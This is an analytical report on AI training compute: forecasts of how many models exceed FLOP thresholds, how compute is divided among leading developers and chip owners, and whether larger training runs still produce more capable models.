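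However, one unusually large run can raise a frontier-relative threshold sharply. Before Grok-3, the largest model with a compute figure on the list of 33 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in February 2025. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would have dropped below the threshold that day, although their capabilities had not changed. Kumar and Manning describe a version that a regulator could hold steady for three months at a time, which would at least make the jumps predictable.

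Applying the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run, and since mid-2025 nobody outside the companies can be sure of it. If Grok 4 is the largest, the threshold is a tenth of its compute, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a laboratory has completed an undisclosed run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and only Grok-3 on the list of 33 would pass. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because we can check a model against it without knowing about other models.

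### Two forecasts from 2025

In spring 2025, two groups predicted how quickly the counts would grow. Both used Epoch AI's data on notable models, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent sources.

Kumar and Manning started with the total compute used for AI and worked down to individual models. To estimate how fast the total was growing, they combined Epoch AI's data, which showed training compute growing 6.3-fold a year, with Romeo Dean's forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, which had AI compute growing 3.4-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of Epoch's, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses. Then they divided the training compute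 among models of different sizes using the curve above, drew models at random until they had used up that compute, and counted how many were over each threshold. They ran this procedure 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs.

The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, it is 81 models, with an interval of 45 to 148. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year, with a wide interval of 6 to 35 over the period. The medians for 10^25 FLOP imply about 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. This annual count rises by eight to ten each year, much like the third column of the invented example and for the same reason.

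Epoch AI's forecast starts by estimating the compute used in the largest training run, multiplying spending on the computing cluster by performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then takes the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, expressed as fractions of the largest, and adjusts this distribution so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, it draws from the distribution the number of models that developers are projected to release that year.

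The forecast has three scenarios:

- In the median scenario, past trends continue. The largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and 11 models a year are near the frontier.
- The conservative scenario has spending level off at $30 billion for a cluster. Only one or two developers keep up, with three models a year near the frontier.
- In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. The largest cluster costs $1 trillion, and 56 models a year are near the frontier.

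These assumptions give 235, 61 and 528 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, respectively. Epoch AI expected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one.

Epoch AI lowered its spending assumptions after checking how much electricity the training runs would need. The aggressive scenario in the first version included a $2 trillion cluster, which would have needed more power than even a high-end forecast projected for all AI data centres.

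| Models above 10^26 FLOP by | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |

The gap in 2027 is at least partly because Kumar and Manning assume that a smaller share of all compute will go to training from that year on. Epoch AI also projects that the largest training run will grow slightly faster, at 4.6-fold a year.

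Epoch AI tested its method more strictly. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at four high thresholds and was off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. Kumar and Manning also compared their method's estimates with past counts, and the true counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell inside their 90 percent intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, which seems too strong because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Some of the intervals were also very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 FLOP by 2023.

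Epoch AI tested which inputs affect how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP. In the near term, the number of models close to the frontier has a large effect. By 2030 it has little effect, because 10^26 FLOP will be so far behind the frontier that most models above it will have used far less compute than the largest. A count of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would therefore provide very little evidence of how many developers could match the leader.

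Neither forecast predicts the number of developers, which Epoch AI lists as future work. The list of 33 has nearly three models per developer. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's 15 models a year near the frontier would come from five or six developers. This is a rough guess, because the list covers more than two years and a developer releases fewer large models in a single year.

### Checking the forecasts in late 2026

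Kumar and Manning's forecasts were close to the observed counts through mid-2025, the latest point at which they could be checked. Their method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. It gave a median of 45 for the end of 2025, and the 33 models known by mid-2025 are about halfway between the two forecasts.

Three models have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP, which is at the very bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and well below the 12 to 38 they expected by the end of 2026. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because public estimates for leading models nearly stopped in mid-2025 and 20 more models without estimates could be above 10^26. We also can't assume that leading models from 2026 exceeded 10^26 just because they are better than Grok-3, since developers also improve models by using compute more efficiently.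 For 10^27 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median was two models by the end of 2026, and their interval included zero. No known model is that large.

Some of the inputs are easier to check. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Emberson's rate is somewhat slower than Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold and very close to Dean's 3.4-fold. But Dean got that figure by expecting the stock of AI compute to grow only 2.25-fold a year and AI developers to use a rising share of it.

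The weaker input is the share of compute that goes to training released models. Kumar and Manning took their figure of 40 percent from Dean and acknowledged that public estimates vary widely. When they tried the much higher shares from an economic model by Epoch AI, which start at 90 percent, their method gave 46 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, nearly twice the number Epoch AI had found. Denain and Wu estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending on compute in 2024 went to final runs, which suggests that 40 percent of all compute is too high, at least for OpenAI. A constant error would do limited harm to a forecast of growth. But the forecast would go wrong if developers shifted compute from final runs to experiments and serving customers faster than Kumar and Manning assumed, because the number of large released models would then grow more slowly than the stock of chips.

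### What the largest model share can show

Kumar and Manning's method needs an assumption about the size of each year's largest model. They express this size as the largest model share, the fraction of a year's total training compute for released models used to train the largest one. They also propose the share as a measure of concentration. They argue that if the largest model took 50 percent of the total, at most two developers could train at that scale, because two such models would use all the compute. If it took 5 percent, up to 20 developers could. In general, the maximum number of developers is 1 divided by the largest model share.

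The historical values, from Kumar and Manning's analysis of Epoch AI's data, vary widely. GPT-3 took 46 percent of the total in 2020, Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, took 15 percent in 2022, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 37 percent in 2023. The largest model of 2024, GPT-4o, took about 10 percent. Taken literally, these shares mean that there could have been at most two developers at the top in 2020, six in 2022, two in 2023 and ten in 2024. The last two changes probably occurred because Google made one very large model in 2023 and nobody made one much larger in 2024. It is hard to believe that the number of companies able to train a leading model fell by two-thirds and then rose fivefold in two years.

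The actual number can also be well below the maximum. For 2024, the maximum based on the largest model share was ten developers, but five on the list of 33 released a model that year with at least three-quarters of GPT-4o's estimated compute: OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Zhipu and xAI.

Part of the gap comes from smaller models, which also use some of the total. If model sizes follow Kumar and Manning's curve with k equal to 1, we can work out how many models to expect near the top:

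models within a factor of ten of the largest ≈ 2.3 / largest model share

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. For models within a factor of two, the numerator is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.7. A largest model share of 5 percent then gives about 14 models at half the largest size or more, and a share of 50 percent gives one or two. Kumar and Manning make a similar calculation with an invented total of 10^30 FLOP. They use a single average size for each tenfold range, which is a little cruder, and get 56 models in the top range at a share of 5 percent and five at 50 percent.

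This relationship explains the steady forecast of 14 to 16 models. Kumar and Manning drew the largest model share for each future year from the same range, 5 to 50 percent, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 16 percent. Dividing 2.3 by 0.16 gives 14 or 15. The result doesn't depend on total compute, so the count near the frontier stays level however fast compute grows. The forecast is steady because they assumed steady concentration, so it isn't evidence that concentration will stay the same. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so the largest model share is about 20 percent. The same formula then gives 11 or 12 models near the frontier, close to the 11 that Epoch AI got by extrapolating a trend.

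Kumar and Manning made low shares more likely for 2025 to 2028 than they had been in the past, because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. Without this adjustment, their median for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 falls from 165 to 137. They named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers already training at the largest scale, but Inflection had dropped out a year before their paper appeared.

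Inferring the number of developers from the number of models requires a further assumption, that no developer releases more than one model at the largest scale. Kumar and Manning state this in a footnote and add that the general argument holds without it. The maximum does still hold, since extra models from one developer can only lower the number of developers, but it is less informative. A share of 5 percent allows 20 models, which could come from ten developers releasing two each or from one developer releasing all 20. The two largest known training runs of 2025, for Grok-3 and Grok 4, were both by xAI.

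A more serious weakness is that the argument treats the year's total as fixed, when it is the sum of what developers chose to train and release. If two developers each trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and no one else trained any, the total would be 10^27 and the largest model share would be 50 percent. A third developer could still buy or rent chips and train another model of that size, which would raise the total to 1.5 × 10^27 and lower the share to 33 percent. A 50 percent share therefore shows that at most two developers trained at that scale, not that at most two could have.

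Chips set a limit in the short term, but a much looser one than the training total. At 40 percent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, the length Epoch AI assumes for the largest runs in 2025. A run the size of Grok 4's would therefore need about 150,000 H100s. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. It could handle more than four such runs at once if Anthropic had no other use for the chips.

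## How is AI compute divided among the leading developers?

xAI's models account for about 39 percent of the estimated compute on Epoch AI's list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Yet at the end of 2025 xAI was using only about a tenth of the compute that the five largest American developers had between them. OpenAI ranks third by the first measure and first by the second, and it owns very few chips. The answer depends on which compute one divides, and each choice of total has its own gaps in the data.

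### Shares of known training runs

The 25 models for which Epoch AI gives an estimate took about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP in all. Adding up each developer's models gives these shares:

| Developer | Models with an estimate | Models without | Sum of estimates (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 4.9 × 10^26 | 39% |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 23% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 12% |
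| Meta | 2 | 0 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 4 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5% |
| Seven others | 10 | 0 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 13% |

The HHI of the twelve shares is about 2,340, equivalent to 4.3 developers of equal size. The individual shares are implausible, although this summary figure seems reasonable. Grok-3 alone accounts for 37 percent of the total. Without it, xAI would fall from first place to seventh, with a share of about 4 percent. Adding Grok 4 as a separate run would raise xAI's share to 57 percent.

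Google DeepMind comes fifth, with 5 percent, although its parent company owns more AI compute than any other firm. Its share is this low because four of its six models have no estimate and the sum counts their compute as zero, which we can be fairly sure is wrong. OpenAI also has four models without estimates, which would need to average 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third more than GPT-4.5, for OpenAI to match xAI. Sora, a video generator, may not have used that much, but outsiders can't rule it out. If all eight models without estimates used only the minimum, xAI would still have 37 percent.

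A sum of known training runs is a poor guide to who has the most compute, because it mostly reflects which developers publish details and which have made one very large model. More than half of Meta's total comes from Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The estimates are also uncertain. Anthropic's share would be 16 percent at the low end of Epoch AI's compute range for Claude Opus 4 and 26 percent at the high end.

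### Compute in use at the end of 2025

A better starting point is all the chips each developer can use, whether for research, training or serving customers. Epoch AI published estimates of this for December 2025. The last two columns below show each developer's share of the five developers' combined compute and of a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of the world |
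|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% | 4% |

The squared shares of the five are about 809, 668, 377, 264 and 101. They sum to an HHI of about 2,220, which corresponds to an effective number of 4.5. The HHI is above the 1,800 that US merger policy calls highly concentrated, but any five firms would exceed that threshold, because even five equal shares give an HHI of 2,000. The index mainly shows that the five are fairly close in size.

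The group of five also leaves out some developers that may be large. Epoch AI knows little about the laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon, and it hasn't yet covered Chinese ones. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100-equivalents. If four Chinese laboratories had divided all of that Chinese-owned compute equally, the HHI for the nine developers would have been about 1,690, below the merger line.

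The five developers hold about 38 percent of the world total and add only about 325 points to the index. How much the remaining compute adds depends on who uses it. Epoch AI suggests that it goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts or generate video. If all of those users were tiny, the effective number would be about 31. Their presence doesn't make it any easier to become a sixth leading developer, so the world total is a better denominator for measuring the leaders' share of AI compute than for counting the leaders.

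The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation, assuming a delay of one quarter. A delay of two quarters would leave 12 million, and the five developers' share would then probably be just under half. It would be 51 percent if only the world total changed, but the longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from chip sales.

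### How Epoch AI made the estimates

OpenAI's figure has the best support. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix at the time, after a delay for installation. Epoch AI then calculates the number of chips by dividing the added power by the power each type of chip draws, including its share of the server's power.

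The estimate rises from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more computation per watt. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the 2025 figure from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the hourly price of chips, and got 1.64 million.

OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's compute on that number, with wide error bars because it is a competitor's estimate. About half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly three-quarters as much compute per megawatt as the rest of Anthropic's fleet, but Epoch AI's estimate is not very sensitive to this split. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which is also consistent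 with a total above one million H100-equivalents.

Anthropic's spending fits less well. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42 percent of OpenAI's, but according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. If Anthropic had paid the same price per unit of compute as OpenAI, and its fleet had grown at the same pace through the year, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little public evidence for either.

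For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies three numbers:

- Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents.
- About 69 percent of them were up and running, which leaves 3.4 million.
- DeepMind used about 46 percent of those, or 1.58 million.

The estimate that DeepMind accounts for 46 percent of Google's AI compute is weak because it is the average of two guesses by Epoch AI. Half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves business customers of DeepMind's Gemini models as well as outside firms renting chips. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of this half, with a plausible range of 20 to 60 percent, and 57 percent of the other half, with a plausible range of 40 to 80 percent.

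The estimate for Meta has the same problem, because Meta also uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assigns about half of Meta's working chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs and calls this split "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate, since nearly all its compute was in two known sites near Memphis. Even so, Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000, while its announcement gives 615,000. In the documentation, Epoch AI assigns a one-in-three chance that a further group of chips was already in use.

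The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable either. The estimate for Anthropic includes the compute that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for it. This is about a tenth of Anthropic's total. The estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out the equivalent compute at Microsoft.

### How firm is the ranking?

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of results from many random draws of the uncertain inputs. If the errors in the estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind were independent and roughly log-normal, the chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI would be just under 40 percent. Under the same assumptions, the chance would be about 30 percent that Meta had more than Anthropic and about 8 percent that Anthropic had more than OpenAI.

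The last of these is probably too high, because the errors are not independent. OpenAI produced both its own figure of 1.9 GW and the 1.4 GW estimate for Anthropic, and it presumably counted both in a similar way. Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money. Epoch AI also warns in its guide to chip ownership that two owners' intervals can overlap merely because nobody knows exactly how many chips Nvidia sold. A higher Nvidia total would raise both owners' figures together and leave their order unchanged.

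These estimates are a fairly reliable guide to how many comparable developers there are, but not to which one leads. With the other four developers at their medians, DeepMind is behind both OpenAI and Anthropic at the bottom of its interval and far ahead of everyone at the top. The HHI doesn't depend on which firm holds which share, and it rises only from about 2,220 to 2,450 between these two cases, which lowers the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 4.1.

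Concentration among the five leading developers hardly changed in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 are 420,000 H100-equivalents for DeepMind, 386,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for xAI, which give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 2,200. During 2025 their combined compute grew more than fourfold while the world's stock of AI chips tripled, so their share of the world's compute rose. These are rough estimates for a single year and don't establish a trend.

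### Who owns the chips

Dividing compute by ownership rather than use gives a different list of firms. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 percent. Google owns 5 million H100-equivalents, about four-fifths of the compute that the five leading developers were using together.

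Google alone therefore adds 625 points to the world HHI for owned chips. The other four hold about 46 percent together and add at least another 530, so the index is at least 1,150. The five developers in the earlier table add only 325 points to the corresponding HHI for use. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use at the frontier, at least when we measure both against the world total.

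OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures, but they can still control how they use the compute they rent. A developer with a contract for several years (typically five, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis) can decide from day to day whether to use the chips to run experiments, train a model or serve customers. When the contract ends, the owner decides who gets the chips and at what price. The use figures are therefore a better guide to who can train a large model this year, while the ownership figures are more useful for identifying who could cut a developer off, or whom a government would need to approach to control large amounts of compute.

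Chip owners also compete with the developers that rent from them. Google rents chips to Anthropic while DeepMind develops rival models, and SpaceX has done the same since 2026. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. In the December 2025 figures, moving Colossus 1 alone (about 280,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's later estimate) from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would raise the HHI among the five by about 130 points, to 2,350, but would not change the ownership index. A rise of that size would count against a merger, although no firm has disappeared here.

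SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, and its deal with Anthropic left around 1.1 million of them for SpaceXAI. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. Those chips are probably equal to about 280,000 H100s, so SpaceXAI's capacity would drop to about 0.8 million, or slightly less after a smaller deal with the start-up Reflection AI, until SpaceX installs more chips.

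OpenAI and Anthropic may come to rent a smaller share of the compute they use. Both are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026. Purchases on that scale would increase how much compute they own without necessarily changing how much they can use.

### Research compute and final runs

A developer's total compute includes the chips that serve its customers, which don't help build its next model. Without those chips, the gap between the leaders is smaller. OpenAI used half of its compute for research and training in 2025, which was about 900,000 H100-equivalents and cost around $8 billion. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's compute bill was therefore 2.4 times Anthropic's overall, but about twice Anthropic's for research and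 training.

DeepMind may well have had more R&D compute than OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent almost $17 billion in 2025 on a category of expenses that consists mainly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D that year, including staff and other costs, but Google gets much more compute per dollar because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for R&D. The evidence is weak because nobody outside Google knows how much of the money was spent on compute.

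Narrowing the total further, to the final training runs of released models, can change how developers rank. The last column below shows each company's R&D compute spending multiplied by the percentages Denain and Wu found.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Part spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
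| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Z.ai spent about 50% more than MiniMax on R&D compute but apparently less on final training runs. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute but 15 times as much on final training runs. Comparing only the final runs behind released models would therefore understate OpenAI's lead over MiniMax in R&D compute spending by more than half.

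These percentages are rough. Denain and Wu took R&D spending from the two Chinese companies' stock market filings but had to estimate the cost of final training runs from the compute they used. They assumed chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of top speed during pretraining and slower during reinforcement learning. Because companies pay for a model's compute months before releasing it, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later. The spending periods also differ, covering calendar 2024 for OpenAI and twelve months running into 2025 for the others.

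MiniMax's result depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The median estimate, $18 million, is about 40 percent of MiniMax's total for final training runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's percentage falls to 12.2, close to Z.ai's. That is a lower bound, because the R&D spending in the denominator still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing them. Z.ai's percentage may be too high, because its R&D figure covers outside computing services but not hardware it owns.

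Despite these uncertainties, the finding that final training runs take a minority of the money holds. Reversing it would require an error of more than a factor of two for MiniMax and of four or five for the others. The exact ratios are much less certain, and they are shares of dollars rather than of operations.

### Spending in 2026

Epoch AI has not yet published a full set of estimates for 2026, and the December 2025 figures are already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet in December 2025.

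Spending gives some idea of how the division of compute has changed. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and $9.9 billion in the third quarter. The best public figure for OpenAI is its planned spending on compute for 2026, which its president, Greg Brockman, testified would be about $50 billion, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its 2026 total will be nearly $29 billion, or 57 percent of OpenAI's planned total, up from 42 percent in 2025.

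Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending has been growing more slowly, at about threefold a year. Some forecasters expected Anthropic to catch up by the end of 2026, with each company having 5 to 6 GW of capacity. The order of the top three could by then be quite different from that in the 2025 table, and SpaceXAI's deals have already strengthened Anthropic's position and weakened its own.

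Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion overstates the growth in its computing power. It includes $5 billion for short-term compute, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If the short-term price was, say, twice as high, the $9.9 billion bought only as much as $7.4 billion would have at the longer-term price. SpaceX's deal with Google works out at about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of $1.95 for what Anthropic paid in 2024. Shares of spending now partly reflect how urgently each developer needed compute.

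Even a perfect count of H100-equivalents would miss some differences between fleets, because serving a model also depends on hardware features other than top speed, such as how fast a chip can read its memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the year, while its capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much. A developer with newer chips may therefore be able to serve more customers than its share of H100-equivalents suggests, which could free other chips for training.

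Anthropic has also committed to far more compute than it now uses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its commitments at $895.4 billion. That sum would last more than 22 years at the third-quarter rate of spending, so the contracts only make sense if Anthropic expects to keep growing very quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on leading developers' compute growth.

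### How quickly could two developers take most of the world's compute?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Its later medians give 18 percent. To show how fast such a share could grow, it started from 20 percent and supposed that the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

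share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in about 2.4 years and passes 80 percent within five. The last column below shows what everyone else would have to do for these assumptions to hold.

| Year | Share of the two developers | Growth of all other compute in the preceding year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
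| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

The formula gives a share above 100 percent in the sixth year, so one of the growth rates has to change before then. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and uses it to make this point. Either the two companies slow down to match the world's supply of chips, or their demand makes the whole supply grow faster. If everyone else's compute instead keeps growing 2.75-fold a year, as in the first year of the example, the two developers' share still roughly doubles in 2.6 years, but after five years it is 62 percent rather than 84 percent.

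The result is also sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. If the world total grows 3.3-fold a year, which is Emberson's figure, the two companies' share takes 3.6 years to double. A more recent measure suggests that the total will grow more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to about the same rate. The two companies could then double their share in a year and a half, if they could still find enough chips to quadruple their own compute each year.

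Forecasts of concentration have risen as OpenAI and Anthropic have grown. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, expected the largest two or three developers to have shares of 15 to 20 percent by December 2027. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, now expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. At Epoch AI's illustrative growth rates, their combined share would pass 50 percent in early 2029.

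Patel argues that the two will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. The second claim in the argument is that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so the added capacity will soon exceed everything installed before. This second claim seems right, and it explains how shares could change so fast. But taking half of the new capacity can only raise their share of the total towards half. To hold most of the world's compute, they would need well over half of the chips installed in 2028.

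## Does more training compute still mean a more capable model?

Counting models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP identifies the leading developers only if larger training runs produce better models. For years they generally did, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much weaker. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

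### The historical link

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated by counting operations, and probably used 60 to 70 times as much for GPT-4. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. OpenAI's methods also improved between the two models, so the extra compute doesn't explain the whole gain.

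Models from one family are a cleaner test because they were trained with the same methods. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Meta's Llama 3.1 models score 115 with 8 billion parameters, 125 with 70 billion and 128 with 405 billion. The largest took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest, so a tenfold increase in compute added about seven points on average.

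The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describes this relationship as a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the developer's methods are. The paper's estimates of k from three generations of Llama models average 0.168. At that average, using ten times the compute with unchanged methods would add 0.39 to the capability score, a little over a third of the 1.05 gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

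Compute also correlates with the length of the tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a given model completes half the time. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, combined METR's figures with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that ten times the compute was associated with tasks about five times as long. Some of that increase came from better methods. Compute accounted for 73 percent of the variation, but release date was a better predictor. Among GPT models alone, the fit was closer and the increase was 3.2-fold, but this result is based on only four models.

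### Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Several models from 2025 fit the pattern badly. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and index scores.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 137.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
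| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |

Grok-3 used about seven times as much compute as GPT-4.5. At the rate for Llama 3.1, that should have given it a six-point lead, but it led by only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. It scored below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used perhaps a fourteenth as much compute, and below OpenAI's o1 from two months earlier. These two comparisons are a little unfair to Grok-3. Claude's score comes from a version that could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, and the entries for Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 have no such allowance. Still, ranking developers by their largest run in February 2025 would have put xAI far ahead, even though its model was roughly level with several others.

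xAI's next model improved a great deal with hardly any more compute. Grok 4 used about 9 percent more than Grok-3 and scored almost nine points higher.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 is a stronger counterexample, because it scored 13 points higher. The size of both runs is uncertain. GPT-4.5 is the most likely candidate for the second model that forecasters placed above 10^26 in April 2025, but Epoch AI's mid-2025 figure in the table is below that threshold. GPT-5 would also be below 10^26 if Epoch AI's figure is right, but it could be on either side if GPT-4.5 was above it.

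### Anthropic's disclosure

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an article on how laboratories might measure capability in order to slow down together. The same day, Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, posted on X that outsiders tended to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used considerably less.

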